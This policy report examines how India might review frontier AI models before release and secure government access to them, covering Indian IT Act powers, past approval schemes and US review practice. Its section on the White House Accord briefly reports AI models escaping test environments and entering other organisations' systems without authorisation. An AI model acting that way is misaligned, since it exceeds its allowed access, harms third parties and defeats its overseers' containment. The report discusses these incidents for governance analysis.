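# India's options for reviewing powerful AI models before deployment and securing government access to them

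## India's reliance on foreign AI models and its turn towards regulation

India uses AI on a large scale, but foreign companies working under other governments' laws build the strongest models. The Indian government therefore needs to work out how to examine powerful models before companies offer them to the Indian public, and how its own agencies can use the most advanced models, including a few that developers do not offer for general sale. Until mid-2026, the government planned to manage AI through existing laws and voluntary commitments by companies. It has since said that India needs a dedicated AI law and has promised a consultation paper, which was still unpublished on 6 December 2026.

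### Where frontier models come from

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can summarise a court judgment, write software or look for security holes in a bank's network, so a regulator cannot determine its risks from a stated use. As AI models improve, a frontier model may become ordinary within a year.

American companies, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), wrote in his foreword to Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that a few global players hold most of the world's AI computing power, data and models.

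India is trying to narrow the gap. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion) programme for computing, data, models and safety work. By August 2025 the Mission was offering startups and researchers subsidised access to some 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Nadkarni's August *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) cites later government figures of twenty proposals for Indian models, eight of them for small ones, and 9.3 million GPU-hours across 237 projects. Those hours equal about ten days of work for all 38,000 chips. The Mission may well produce useful models for Indian languages and industries, but it has not produced a substitute for the most advanced foreign models.

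Most legal powers are weaker abroad, so it matters where an AI developer is based. The developer's home government can demand documents, question staff and, if its law allows, hold back a release while the model is still only on the company's machines. The government of a country that has only users usually first gets access to the model on launch day, through a website or programming interface that may run on servers abroad.

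India has met this difficulty before with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through a remote server. India has a registration system for VPN providers, but many serve Indian customers from abroad without registering, Krishnan told reporters in July 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He also said the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people misused them to switch off battery-operated vehicles remotely. The government had leverage in that case because both companies have a large Indian business to protect, but it made the request after the harm. Removing apps from stores would not block a model that users reach through a browser, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

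India can still impose duties on the Indian banks and telecom companies that build on a foreign model, refuse to buy from a developer that will not cooperate, or block a service. Blocking is the strongest of these measures but probably the hardest to use, because Indian users would lose the model. The size of the Indian market gives developers a reason to cooperate, though it is unclear how much they would accept to stay in it. A foreign government can also cut off access regardless of what India or the developer wants, and the June 2026 cut-off of Anthropic's models made this theoretical concern a practical one.

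### Reviewing a model and having the use of it

In a pre-deployment review, a government, or someone acting for it, examines a model before the public can use it. The review can be voluntary or required. The examiner might check whether the model helps a novice attack a power grid, or whether its safeguards work in Hindi and Tamil as well as in English. Government access means government agencies can use an advanced model themselves, either to test it or to do work such as finding flaws in their own software.

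People conflate pre-deployment review with government access because testing a model requires some access to it, but in practice having one does not provide the other. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models, which have strong cyber abilities, and lets selected organisations use them through Project Glasswing, a programme it announced in April 2026 for finding and fixing software flaws. An Indian review limited to public releases would not cover these models. Nor would a Mythos account give an Indian agency any say over the next chatbot that a developer offers to Indian schoolchildren.

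Reviewing models before deployment can also conflict with securing government access to them. Developers decide who can join their restricted programmes, so a country that wants to join has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Strict review could strain that relationship or lead a company to launch in India later than elsewhere. It could also help India gain access if developers see a government that tests models competently as a safer partner. Which effect would be stronger is unclear, and probably depends more on how India designs its review than on whether it has one.

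### The Indian institutions

Several bodies would have a part in either task:

- MeitY leads on AI policy and is the ministry responsible for AI governance overall.
- The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the national agency for cybersecurity incidents, and it coordinates responses and sends out threat advisories.
- The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) protects designated essential computer systems across strategic sectors.
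- The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government set up under the IndiaAI Mission, researches AI risks, drafts standards and tests systems.
- Sectoral regulators each oversee one industry, as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) does for banks and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) does for telecoms.

The Safety Institute is a looser organisation than its name suggests. Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* reported that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called it a "virtual network" of institutions at an event before India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026. He presented this as a deliberate contrast with places that treat AI safety as a legal problem.

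Sectoral regulators, by contrast, have legal powers and regularly use them. Nadkarni's July *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reports that in early June 2026 the RBI told banks and other firms under its supervision to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from frontier AI by the end of that month. But the RBI can only regulate how those firms use a model. A general-purpose model sold to everybody belongs to no single sector, and India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies, a gap that the committee behind the Guidelines acknowledged.

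### The Guidelines of November 2025

The Guidelines are advisory and not binding, and took about two years to produce. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee of that group wrote a draft, which MeitY published for comment in January 2025. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to work through the more than 2,500 submissions, and the ministry released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025. Some later reports date them to 2026, probably because the government presented them again at the February summit.

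The top level consists of seven principles, or sutras, which the committee adapted from an RBI report on AI in finance. Most of them, such as accountability and fairness, would fit any country's AI policy. "Innovation over Restraint" is more distinctive. It gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal. The committee also described India's general approach as governing the applications of AI through sectoral regulators rather than regulating the underlying technology. That choice has large consequences for pre-deployment review, which examines the underlying technology itself. A government reviewing a frontier model before release has to assess its general capabilities, before any bank or hospital has put it to a particular use.

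The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. Existing statutes already covered many harms. For instance, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code cover the use of deepfakes to impersonate someone, and the data protection law covers training on personal data without consent. The committee favoured targeted amendments to close individual gaps. For example, it wanted the government to re-examine the law against prenatal sex selection because an AI model that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus.

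The committee proposed voluntary industry codes, technical standards and self-certification for risks that the law did not yet cover. None of these would be legally enforceable. It wanted companies to publish reports on the risks their systems pose in India and to share sensitive parts confidentially with regulators. The government would reward firms that took part with official endorsement, technical help or entry to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test new technology under supervision and with some legal immunity. Companies would also face pressure from competitors, civil society and parliamentary hearings.

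India's voluntary measures were always meant to be a first step. According to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, some may become mandatory baseline requirements enforced by regulators as the industry matures, and experience with the voluntary versions would supply the evidence for binding rules. But that evidence has to come from the companies. A foreign developer can publish nothing about India without breaking any rule, which leaves regulators with little evidence on which to base one.

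The Guidelines come closest to addressing pre-deployment review where they advise regulators to avoid compliance-heavy requirements, such as mandatory approvals and licensing conditions, "unless deemed necessary". This discourages prior approval without ruling it out. The committee did not say how to judge necessity and left the choice of instrument to the responsible regulator, so it is unclear who would decide for a model that no regulator is clearly responsible for.

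According to the document, the Safety Institute should test and evaluate AI systems, develop draft standards and testing methods, advise companies, train officials and represent India in the international network of similar institutes. It should also supply risk assessments to a new coordinating body, the AI Governance Group, and to an expert committee that supports the group. The document lists no power for the Institute to require a developer to hand over a model. Enforcement stays with the sectoral regulators, so the Institute can test only what companies choose to show it and advise on what it finds.

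The committee also listed larger risks, including loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and disruption of the AI supply chain through market concentration or geopolitical instability. The last of these fairly describes India's own position. The committee's recommendations on loss of control, though, are mostly about systems already in service: human oversight at critical decision points, monitoring and testing, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where people are too slow to intervene. Its action plan also leaves room in the long term for new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities".

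The government kept to this position for the rest of 2025. On 16 December Krishnan said it would avoid new AI legislation unless absolutely necessary, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025). Three days later the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a new cross-sector AI law at that stage. His statement was published in an official release, the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). It also confirmed that the Guidelines rely on existing laws and create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies with legal standing. The release's title overstates the Guidelines' effect, because they are not binding and any legal restriction on risky deployments has to come from those existing laws.

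### From "not at this stage" to a promised law

The first sign of a change came from the coordinating body, which the government set up in April 2026 under a slightly different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group. Later that month, senior officials said they expected this high-level interministerial body to push for a unified legal framework, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). The framework would apply to every company that operates or offers AI tools in India, including developers of large language models, so it would cover foreign developers without an Indian office, at least on paper. The officials were unnamed and were describing an expectation, so the report is evidence of the mood inside government, not of a decision. Much of the group's reported agenda was economic. It was to steer most AI funding towards a few uses in healthcare,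 agriculture and education, and to plan retraining for people whose jobs AI might displace.

Vaishnaw went further in the second week of June. He told a news agency that "there is a requirement for a new law" because the Information Technology Act dates from 2000 and the world of AI is very different, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*. In July, Nadkarni noted that this appeared to contradict the earlier stance and suggested that the new provisions might become part of a long-planned overhaul of the 2000 Act.

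Krishnan followed on 3 July, at an industry event on cybersecurity in Delhi. He said existing law had been adequate for the first round of concerns, which the government had handled by writing new rules under old statutes. "We may need to make a new law," he added. He gave no timetable but said the right time for AI regulation seemed to be arriving. On 9 July he said the government would start talking to interested groups and begin drafting a law. A little under seven months earlier, he had wanted no new law unless it was absolutely necessary.

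On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw said the government would release a consultation paper within 30 days that would form the basis for regulation (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He also said that a law alone cannot regulate AI and that India would take a "techno-legal approach". The term, which also appears throughout the Guidelines, means building a legal requirement into a system's technical design so that compliance is automatic. A common example is a label embedded in every AI-generated image. It is harder to see how this approach would work for a general-purpose model's ability to help an attacker, since no one has a reliable way to write "do not assist hackers" into a technical standard.

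Little in the October announcement concerned frontier models. Vaishnaw asked for a paper centred on "safety related to AI use", dwelt on deepfakes, and said that industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). A law that fit this description could omit pre-deployment review. The press has reported a proposal to require testing of advanced models, but the government has published no text containing such a requirement.

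On 23 October, at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warrant a law and additional regulation. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain what had changed the government's mind, and that he now said consultation would begin in "the coming weeks" without giving a date. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), under a headline about an AI law coming soon, also reported that consultations on legislation would start within weeks. Vaishnaw also urged the countries with the leading AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. This is closer to model testing than anything in his 8 October speech, but it is a request to other governments and does not commit India to any action.

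The 30 days ended on 7 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the consultation paper's delay in the context of global concerns about AI and encryption. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had published a joint statement about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, which said the companies had restricted access to the findings. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses.

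MeitY's explanation is the clearest official link so far between the promised paper and the most capable models. The ministry may be rewriting the paper to deal with frontier models directly, which would take it well beyond deepfakes and skills. Or it may not want to publish proposals that the next model release would make look dated, in which case the wait could be long, because the models will keep changing.

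## What Indian law already allows, and earlier attempts at prior approval

The promised AI law would add to powers the government already holds. Most of these come from the *Information Technology Act 2000*, which India's Parliament passed with electronic commerce in mind and amended heavily in 2008. None lets the government require a developer to have a model examined before release, but several would give officials some information or leverage. MeitY has tried once, briefly, to create a permission system based on them.

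### Blocking a service

Section 69A lets the central government order its own agencies, or an intermediary such as an internet provider, to block public access to information on any computer. The government must consider the order "necessary or expedient" to protect India's sovereignty and integrity, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with other states, or public order, or to prevent incitement to related offences. It must also record its reasons in writing. An intermediary that disobeys faces a fine and up to seven years in prison.

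Internet providers in India carry out the block, so it works against a foreign developer that has no Indian office and ignores the government's letters. The Act's definition of information includes software, and in June 2020 the government used the section against TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. The government can also act before anyone is harmed, because it only has to find a block expedient and need not show that somebody has committed an offence.

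Section 69A lets officials block a model, but not order its developer to submit it for testing. They could threaten a block unless the developer cooperates, but the threat would need a ground listed in the section. A model that helps a novice attack a power grid plausibly endangers state security, which is a listed ground, but one that gives poor medical advice in Tamil falls well outside the list. Officials could also block a model on launch day and lift the block after testing it. That would come close to a compulsory review, but their written reasons for the block would rest on an untested suspicion.

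Section 69, on interception and decryption, comes closer to compelled access. On similar grounds, or to investigate any offence, the government can order an agency to intercept, monitor or decrypt information. Whoever is in charge of the computer must then give the agency access and technical help. Using this power to test models seems a stretch, because Parliament wrote the section for reading people's communications. A government lawyer might still argue that a model's answers are information a computer generates, so access to the computer includes access to the model. Even on that reading, the government could not use the section to hold back a release.

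### Protecting critical systems

Under section 70, the central government or a state government can declare a computer system protected if it affects critical information infrastructure. The Act defines this as computer resources whose loss would debilitate national security, the economy, public health or safety. The government then decides who may access the system, and the central government prescribes its security practices. Breaking in, or trying to, carries up to ten years in prison. Section 70A provides for a national agency to protect this infrastructure, and NCIIPC fills that role.

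The security practices bind the operator of the system, such as a grid company, but do not directly bind a foreign developer. In most cases the government probably could not declare a frontier model itself a protected system, because the definition concerns computers whose loss would seriously harm the country. But the main worry about a frontier model is what people might do with it while it is working properly.

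Section 70 looks more useful as a way to set conditions on AI developers' customers. The government could prescribe, as a security practice, that operators connect protected systems only to AI models that an approved laboratory has tested. The testing would happen before any harm, and a foreign developer that wanted those customers would have to cooperate. But the rule would not cover the chatbots that most Indians use on their phones.

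### CERT-In's powers to ask and to direct

Section 70B applies most widely. It lets CERT-In call for information from, and give directions to, service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies "and any other person". A frontier developer is covered whether or not it counts as an intermediary.

CERT-In can use the power only for its own functions, which include analysing and forecasting cyber incidents, handling emergencies and issuing guidance. Forecasting gives it the best argument for asking about unreleased models. It could reasonably argue that it needs a developer's cyber test results because it cannot predict attacks on Indian networks without knowing how well the newest models find software flaws. It would have a much weaker case for asking about biological weapons or harm to children.

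Anyone who refuses faces up to a year in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum fine rose from ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) to ₹1 crore (₹10 million, or roughly US$100,000) on 30 November 2023, according to MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023). A frontier developer could easily afford that. The prison term is a more serious threat, but only to people the Indian police can reach. Under section 85, those in charge of an offending company's business are personally liable unless they did not know of the offence or took due care to prevent it. If a developer has an office in India, its managers there would therefore have their own reasons to cooperate.

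The Act covers offences committed abroad by people of any nationality, but Section 75 requires that the conduct involve "a computer, computer system or computer network located in India". A live chatbot with Indian users probably meets this condition, but a developer's refusal to answer questions about an unreleased model running only on American servers probably does not. The Act's reach abroad is therefore weakest before deployment, when the review would take place.

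CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (April 2022) impose a standing duty on companies to report twenty kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them, keep 180 days of system logs in India, and name a contact person. The reportable incidents include attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems, so a bank must report tampering with its AI fraud detector. The directions don't require a developer to report that its new model can break into banks until somebody tries to use it to do so.

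Another clause of the directions lets CERT-In order a company to act, supply information or give assistance for "protective and preventive actions related to cyber incidents", in near real time if necessary. This is the nearest thing in the Act or the directions to a power to examine a model for cyber risk before an attack. CERT-In could probably use it to demand test results or technical help. But if CERT-In ordered a company to postpone a launch, the company could argue in court that the agency had gone beyond its role of responding to incidents and was now licensing products.

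The Internet Society (2022) read the directions as applying to entities "offering services in India", which would include a foreign developer with Indian customers. The experience with VPNs suggests that the directions are hard to enforce against foreign companies. They require VPN providers to keep their customers' names, addresses and reasons for using the service for at least five years. Four years later, Kumar reported that Krishnan was still looking for a way to deal with unregistered foreign providers.

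### Liability for what users do

Under Section 79, an intermediary is not liable for what other people post or send through its service if it exercises due diligence, follows government guidelines, and removes unlawful material once it knows of it or the government notifies it. A company that fails to meet these conditions loses its immunity, but somebody still has to sue or prosecute it over the underlying harm, so the section mostly takes effect after that harm has occurred.

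It is also doubtful whether the section covers chatbot developers. *The Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (2009) defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits a record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to that record. A search engine fits this definition reasonably well, but a language model generates its own answers, which looks more like producing content than transmitting someone else's.

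Lawyers disagree about whether AI companies count as intermediaries under the Information Technology Act. Tripathy (2024), in the law-firm commentary *Analysis*, treated ChatGPT as an intermediary. A lawyer quoted in Mohanty and Sahu's *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024) thought that applying the Act's existing categories to AI stretched them too far. If Tripathy is right, OpenAI owes the government due diligence in India. If the other lawyer is right, OpenAI has neither that duty nor an intermediary's immunity, and could face ordinary liability for what its model produces. Neither reading gives the government a right to test the model.

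### Whether Parliament must legislate

The government could try to fill the gap with rules under the existing Act. Section 87 lets it make rules to carry out the Act, and it has already used that section to impose detailed due-diligence duties on intermediaries. It could add a duty to offer only AI models that an approved laboratory has tested. But rules can only carry out what Parliament has enacted, and Parliament has enacted no scheme for approving AI models, so a company could challenge such a rule. The rule would also not cover developers that are not intermediaries.

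A compulsory review of general-purpose models almost certainly needs new legislation. Without it, the government can ask about cyber risks, set conditions for protected systems, choose what its own departments buy, and invite developers to cooperate. Parliament might be able to amend the 2000 Act instead of passing a separate AI law. Mohanty and Sahu reported in 2024 that MeitY was considering amendments to the Act, partly because they would take less time than a new statute.

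The existing Act lacks a duty that applies at launch, and the government seems to have reached a similar view. Ojha (2026), in the Hindi-language *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी* ("Preparing strict rules for AI"), reported in July that the new law might set a broad risk framework for companies launching AI services in India, and that officials were also reviewing the immunity for intermediaries. These are reported ideas, not a published text.

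### The permission rule of March 2024

MeitY has tried to require prior permission without new legislation. In early 2024, an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot to a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi caused a controversy. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) describes the ministry's response as part of a wider tightening of scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the general election.

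The response was an advisory of 1 March, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It told platforms to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet". It also told them to label such models as possibly unreliable, prevent bias and threats to elections, and report within 15 days on what they had done. The wording was part request and part command. The ministry "advised" and "requested" compliance, but it also wrote that permission "must" come first, called for immediate compliance and warned that breaches of the Act could lead to prosecution.

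IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* pointed out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. Tripathy went further and argued that the permission clause was an overreach, because the Act has no provision for licensing AI. Ignoring the clause was still risky, because a platform's immunity depends on due diligence, and the ministry, having told platforms what it thinks diligence requires, could later fault those that did something else.

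The practical objections were at least as serious. MeitY had not defined an untested or unreliable model, and Tripathy noted that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratories that could determine which models qualified. Even the most widely used models make errors and keep changing, so the clause arguably covered every model. The ministry also had not explained what a company should submit or how officials would decide. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then said on social media that the advisory applied only to significant platforms, but his posts had no legal effect.

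MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, the day before the platforms' reports were due. According to Lexplosion's *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*, the new version dropped the permission requirement and the report. It kept the labels for unreliable models, the duty to prevent bias and the request that synthetic content usable as a deepfake carry identifying metadata. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) listed the eight recipients, including "Microsoft/LinkedIn (for OpenAI)", so the ministry was trying to reach a leading AI developer through another company.

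That indirect route may work better than it looks. Tripathy expected platforms to pass the duties on to developers through contracts requiring audits, warranties and promises to cover losses. A foreign developer that might disregard an Indian advisory would find it harder to refuse these terms from a large customer.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the quick withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility. Mohanty and Sahu saw a government with several competing views of AI, and reported an official's suggestion that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. The official had an obvious interest in distancing the ministry from an unpopular document. Still, Mohanty and Sahu's account fits the advisory's text better, since a ministry that had planned a permission system would presumably have explained how to apply. The episode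 is also poor evidence that prior review cannot work in India, because MeitY had no tests and no one to run them.

### Approvals for telecom equipment and cameras

India has more experience approving hardware. Since June 2021, telecom operators have been allowed to connect new equipment to their networks only if the government has designated both the product and its source as trusted. The National Cyber Security Coordinator runs the scheme, and a committee under the deputy national security adviser makes the decisions. Operators name the equipment they want to buy, and suppliers disclose their ownership and the origin of important components. The committee mainly judges who might control the equipment, and its decisions do not depend on a laboratory finding a flaw.

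The government imposed this duty through operators' licences, so it falls on Indian companies that need those licences to operate. A foreign manufacturer has to satisfy the committee if it wants to sell to them. The main weakness is that operators could keep equipment they had already installed, even if it might not have passed. Assessing a supplier also gives little information about its next software update.

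The government relies on technical tests for internet-connected cameras, which MeitY's Standardisation Testing and Quality Certification (STQC) directorate certifies. Makers submit the camera and its software to a laboratory, and some checks also require source code. The new requirements took effect on 1 April 2026, according to Singh's *Intelligence Agencies Flag Security Risks In 'Made In India' CCTV Cameras*.

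They changed the market quickly. Chinese companies had held about a third of it before April, Business Standard reported in September in *Homegrown firms rush to fill network camera gap as Chinese players blocked* (2026). By then Indian firms had obtained certificates for 196 models and were competing for the business the Chinese companies had lost.

Enforcement went less well. More than 700 of roughly 770 camera listings on Amazon and Flipkart were for models missing from the official public database of approved products, according to a report covered in *Amazon, Flipkart review CCTV camera listings on selling platforms in India* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Certification is therefore hardly limiting what people can buy online, although a missing entry does not prove that a camera is unsafe. The two companies began reviewing third-party sellers' listings only after the problem became public.

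Singh reported that Indian intelligence agencies had also warned that cameras sold under Indian names contained Chinese processors, software and firmware. Buyers who chose an Indian brand for security might therefore have bought much the same technology as before. The agencies also warned that foreign cloud services could expose live footage.

### What would carry over to AI models

The telecom scheme's most useful feature for AI is that it puts the duty on the Indian buyer, who can refuse to sign a contract until the developer cooperates. This does not cover members of the public who use a chatbot in a browser. To cover them, the government would need to impose a duty on the developer itself, with blocking the service as a last resort.

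Vetting the supplier would also suit software that changes weekly. Officials could ask a developer how it tests its models, who can access the trained parameters and how it responds to incidents, and the answers would stay useful through many updates. Vetting the supplier would not be enough on its own, because even a careful developer can miss a dangerous ability in a model it releases.

Camera-style certification is harder to apply to AI models. A laboratory can keep a certified camera and compare it with those on sale, although even a camera may receive new firmware. The developer of a hosted model can change it at any time without renaming it, and outsiders may not be able to tell. If approval took even a month, the version that passed could be out of service before the certificate was issued. Repeating every test for every update would be impractical, so officials would have to decide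 which changes are large enough to require retesting. Open-weight models are easier to certify because a downloaded copy stays the same after testing, though a bad result after release would come too late.

Inspecting source code would not achieve much either. A model's abilities lie in billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read like a program and which developers guard closely. Examiners would learn more by giving the model tasks under supervision.

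A public register of reviewed models would be cheap, and there are far fewer frontier developers than camera sellers. But it would need to name the model that each product uses. Many Indian apps run on another developer's model, just as an Indian-branded camera may run on a Chinese chip, and customers often have no way of knowing.

The comparison with cameras is weakest on the consequences of a refusal. India could shut out Chinese camera makers because Indian firms were able to replace at least some of their products within months. Refusing a frontier model would hurt Indian users much more, and foreign developers know this when they decide how far to cooperate.

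## How other governments examine models before release

Developers rarely hand an unreleased model to a government unless they have something to gain by doing so or something to lose by refusing. The United States has influence because the leading developers are American companies, and the European Union has influence because it has a large market with binding rules. The United Kingdom relies mainly on the skill of its testers. Chinese law requires a company to complete a government filing before it launches a public chatbot.

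### The United States: review by agreement and request

US officials examined frontier models before release in 2026, but no statute required developers to submit them. On its first day in office, President Donald Trump's administration had cancelled an earlier duty to share safety tests, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

The US government relied on agreements with AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, first signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. New deals later brought the number of companies to five and allowed testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards, which let testers see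 what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), added a more formal procedure. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public could wait longer, because the 30 days come before the partners get the model, although press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release.

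The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only that section, and another section preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those laws that same month to issue an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

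The best-documented review is that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by Sol. OpenAI wrote on 26 June that it had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). It said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had shared their names with officials. Two White House offices had made the request, and Quartz (2026) put the number of initial partners at 20. OpenAI proposed customers, and officials gave feedback on them, according to Roytburg and Nolan.

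CAISI then ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from early July, described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying "no such permission is required or granted" because companies alone decide when to release their models.

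The official's statement describes the order accurately but is less convincing as an account of OpenAI's choices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the preview. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said Lutnick warned Altman not to release it publicly without approval from government agencies. Lutnick's department had just used its power against Anthropic. But Axios also reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain OpenAI's cooperation.

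OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its own tests had placed Sol below the level it calls "Cyber Critical". The model had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the code of two web browsers, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. The government asked for a limited launch anyway, before it had set any threshold of its own. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Critics pointed out that a company has no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal.

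### The unpublished US framework

The procedure that the June order called for was ready by early August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to it. The administration chose not to publish the procedure. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order did not classify the framework itself.

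Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. It covers closed models, whose parameters the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It clearly defines neither condition, according to the August report in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. They also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release, which makes sense because an early version may behave quite differently.

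The American framework does not cover open-weight models, so its reviews would not help India judge them. They would help little with closed models either, because the order's benchmark measures cyber abilities and the results stay secret.

Groups that often disagree have objected to the secrecy. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act,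 despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

Even if the government published everything, no outside expert could catch a mistake, because the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding government-funded research centres as independent assessors, because they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends published criteria for trusted partners, which matters to India because Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify.

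CAISI has become weaker and less open. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some observers think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money and attention, but critics worry that officials could soften its findings to suit the industry.

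The American government's leverage comes much more from its jurisdiction over the developers than from the quality of its testing. It can call in their executives, limit their exports and decide whether to buy from them, so companies may treat its requests as nearly mandatory. India could copy the June order's wording and get much less cooperation, because it lacks those powers over the same companies.

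### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

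1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
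4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The clause on accessing other systems was a response to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

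The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility.

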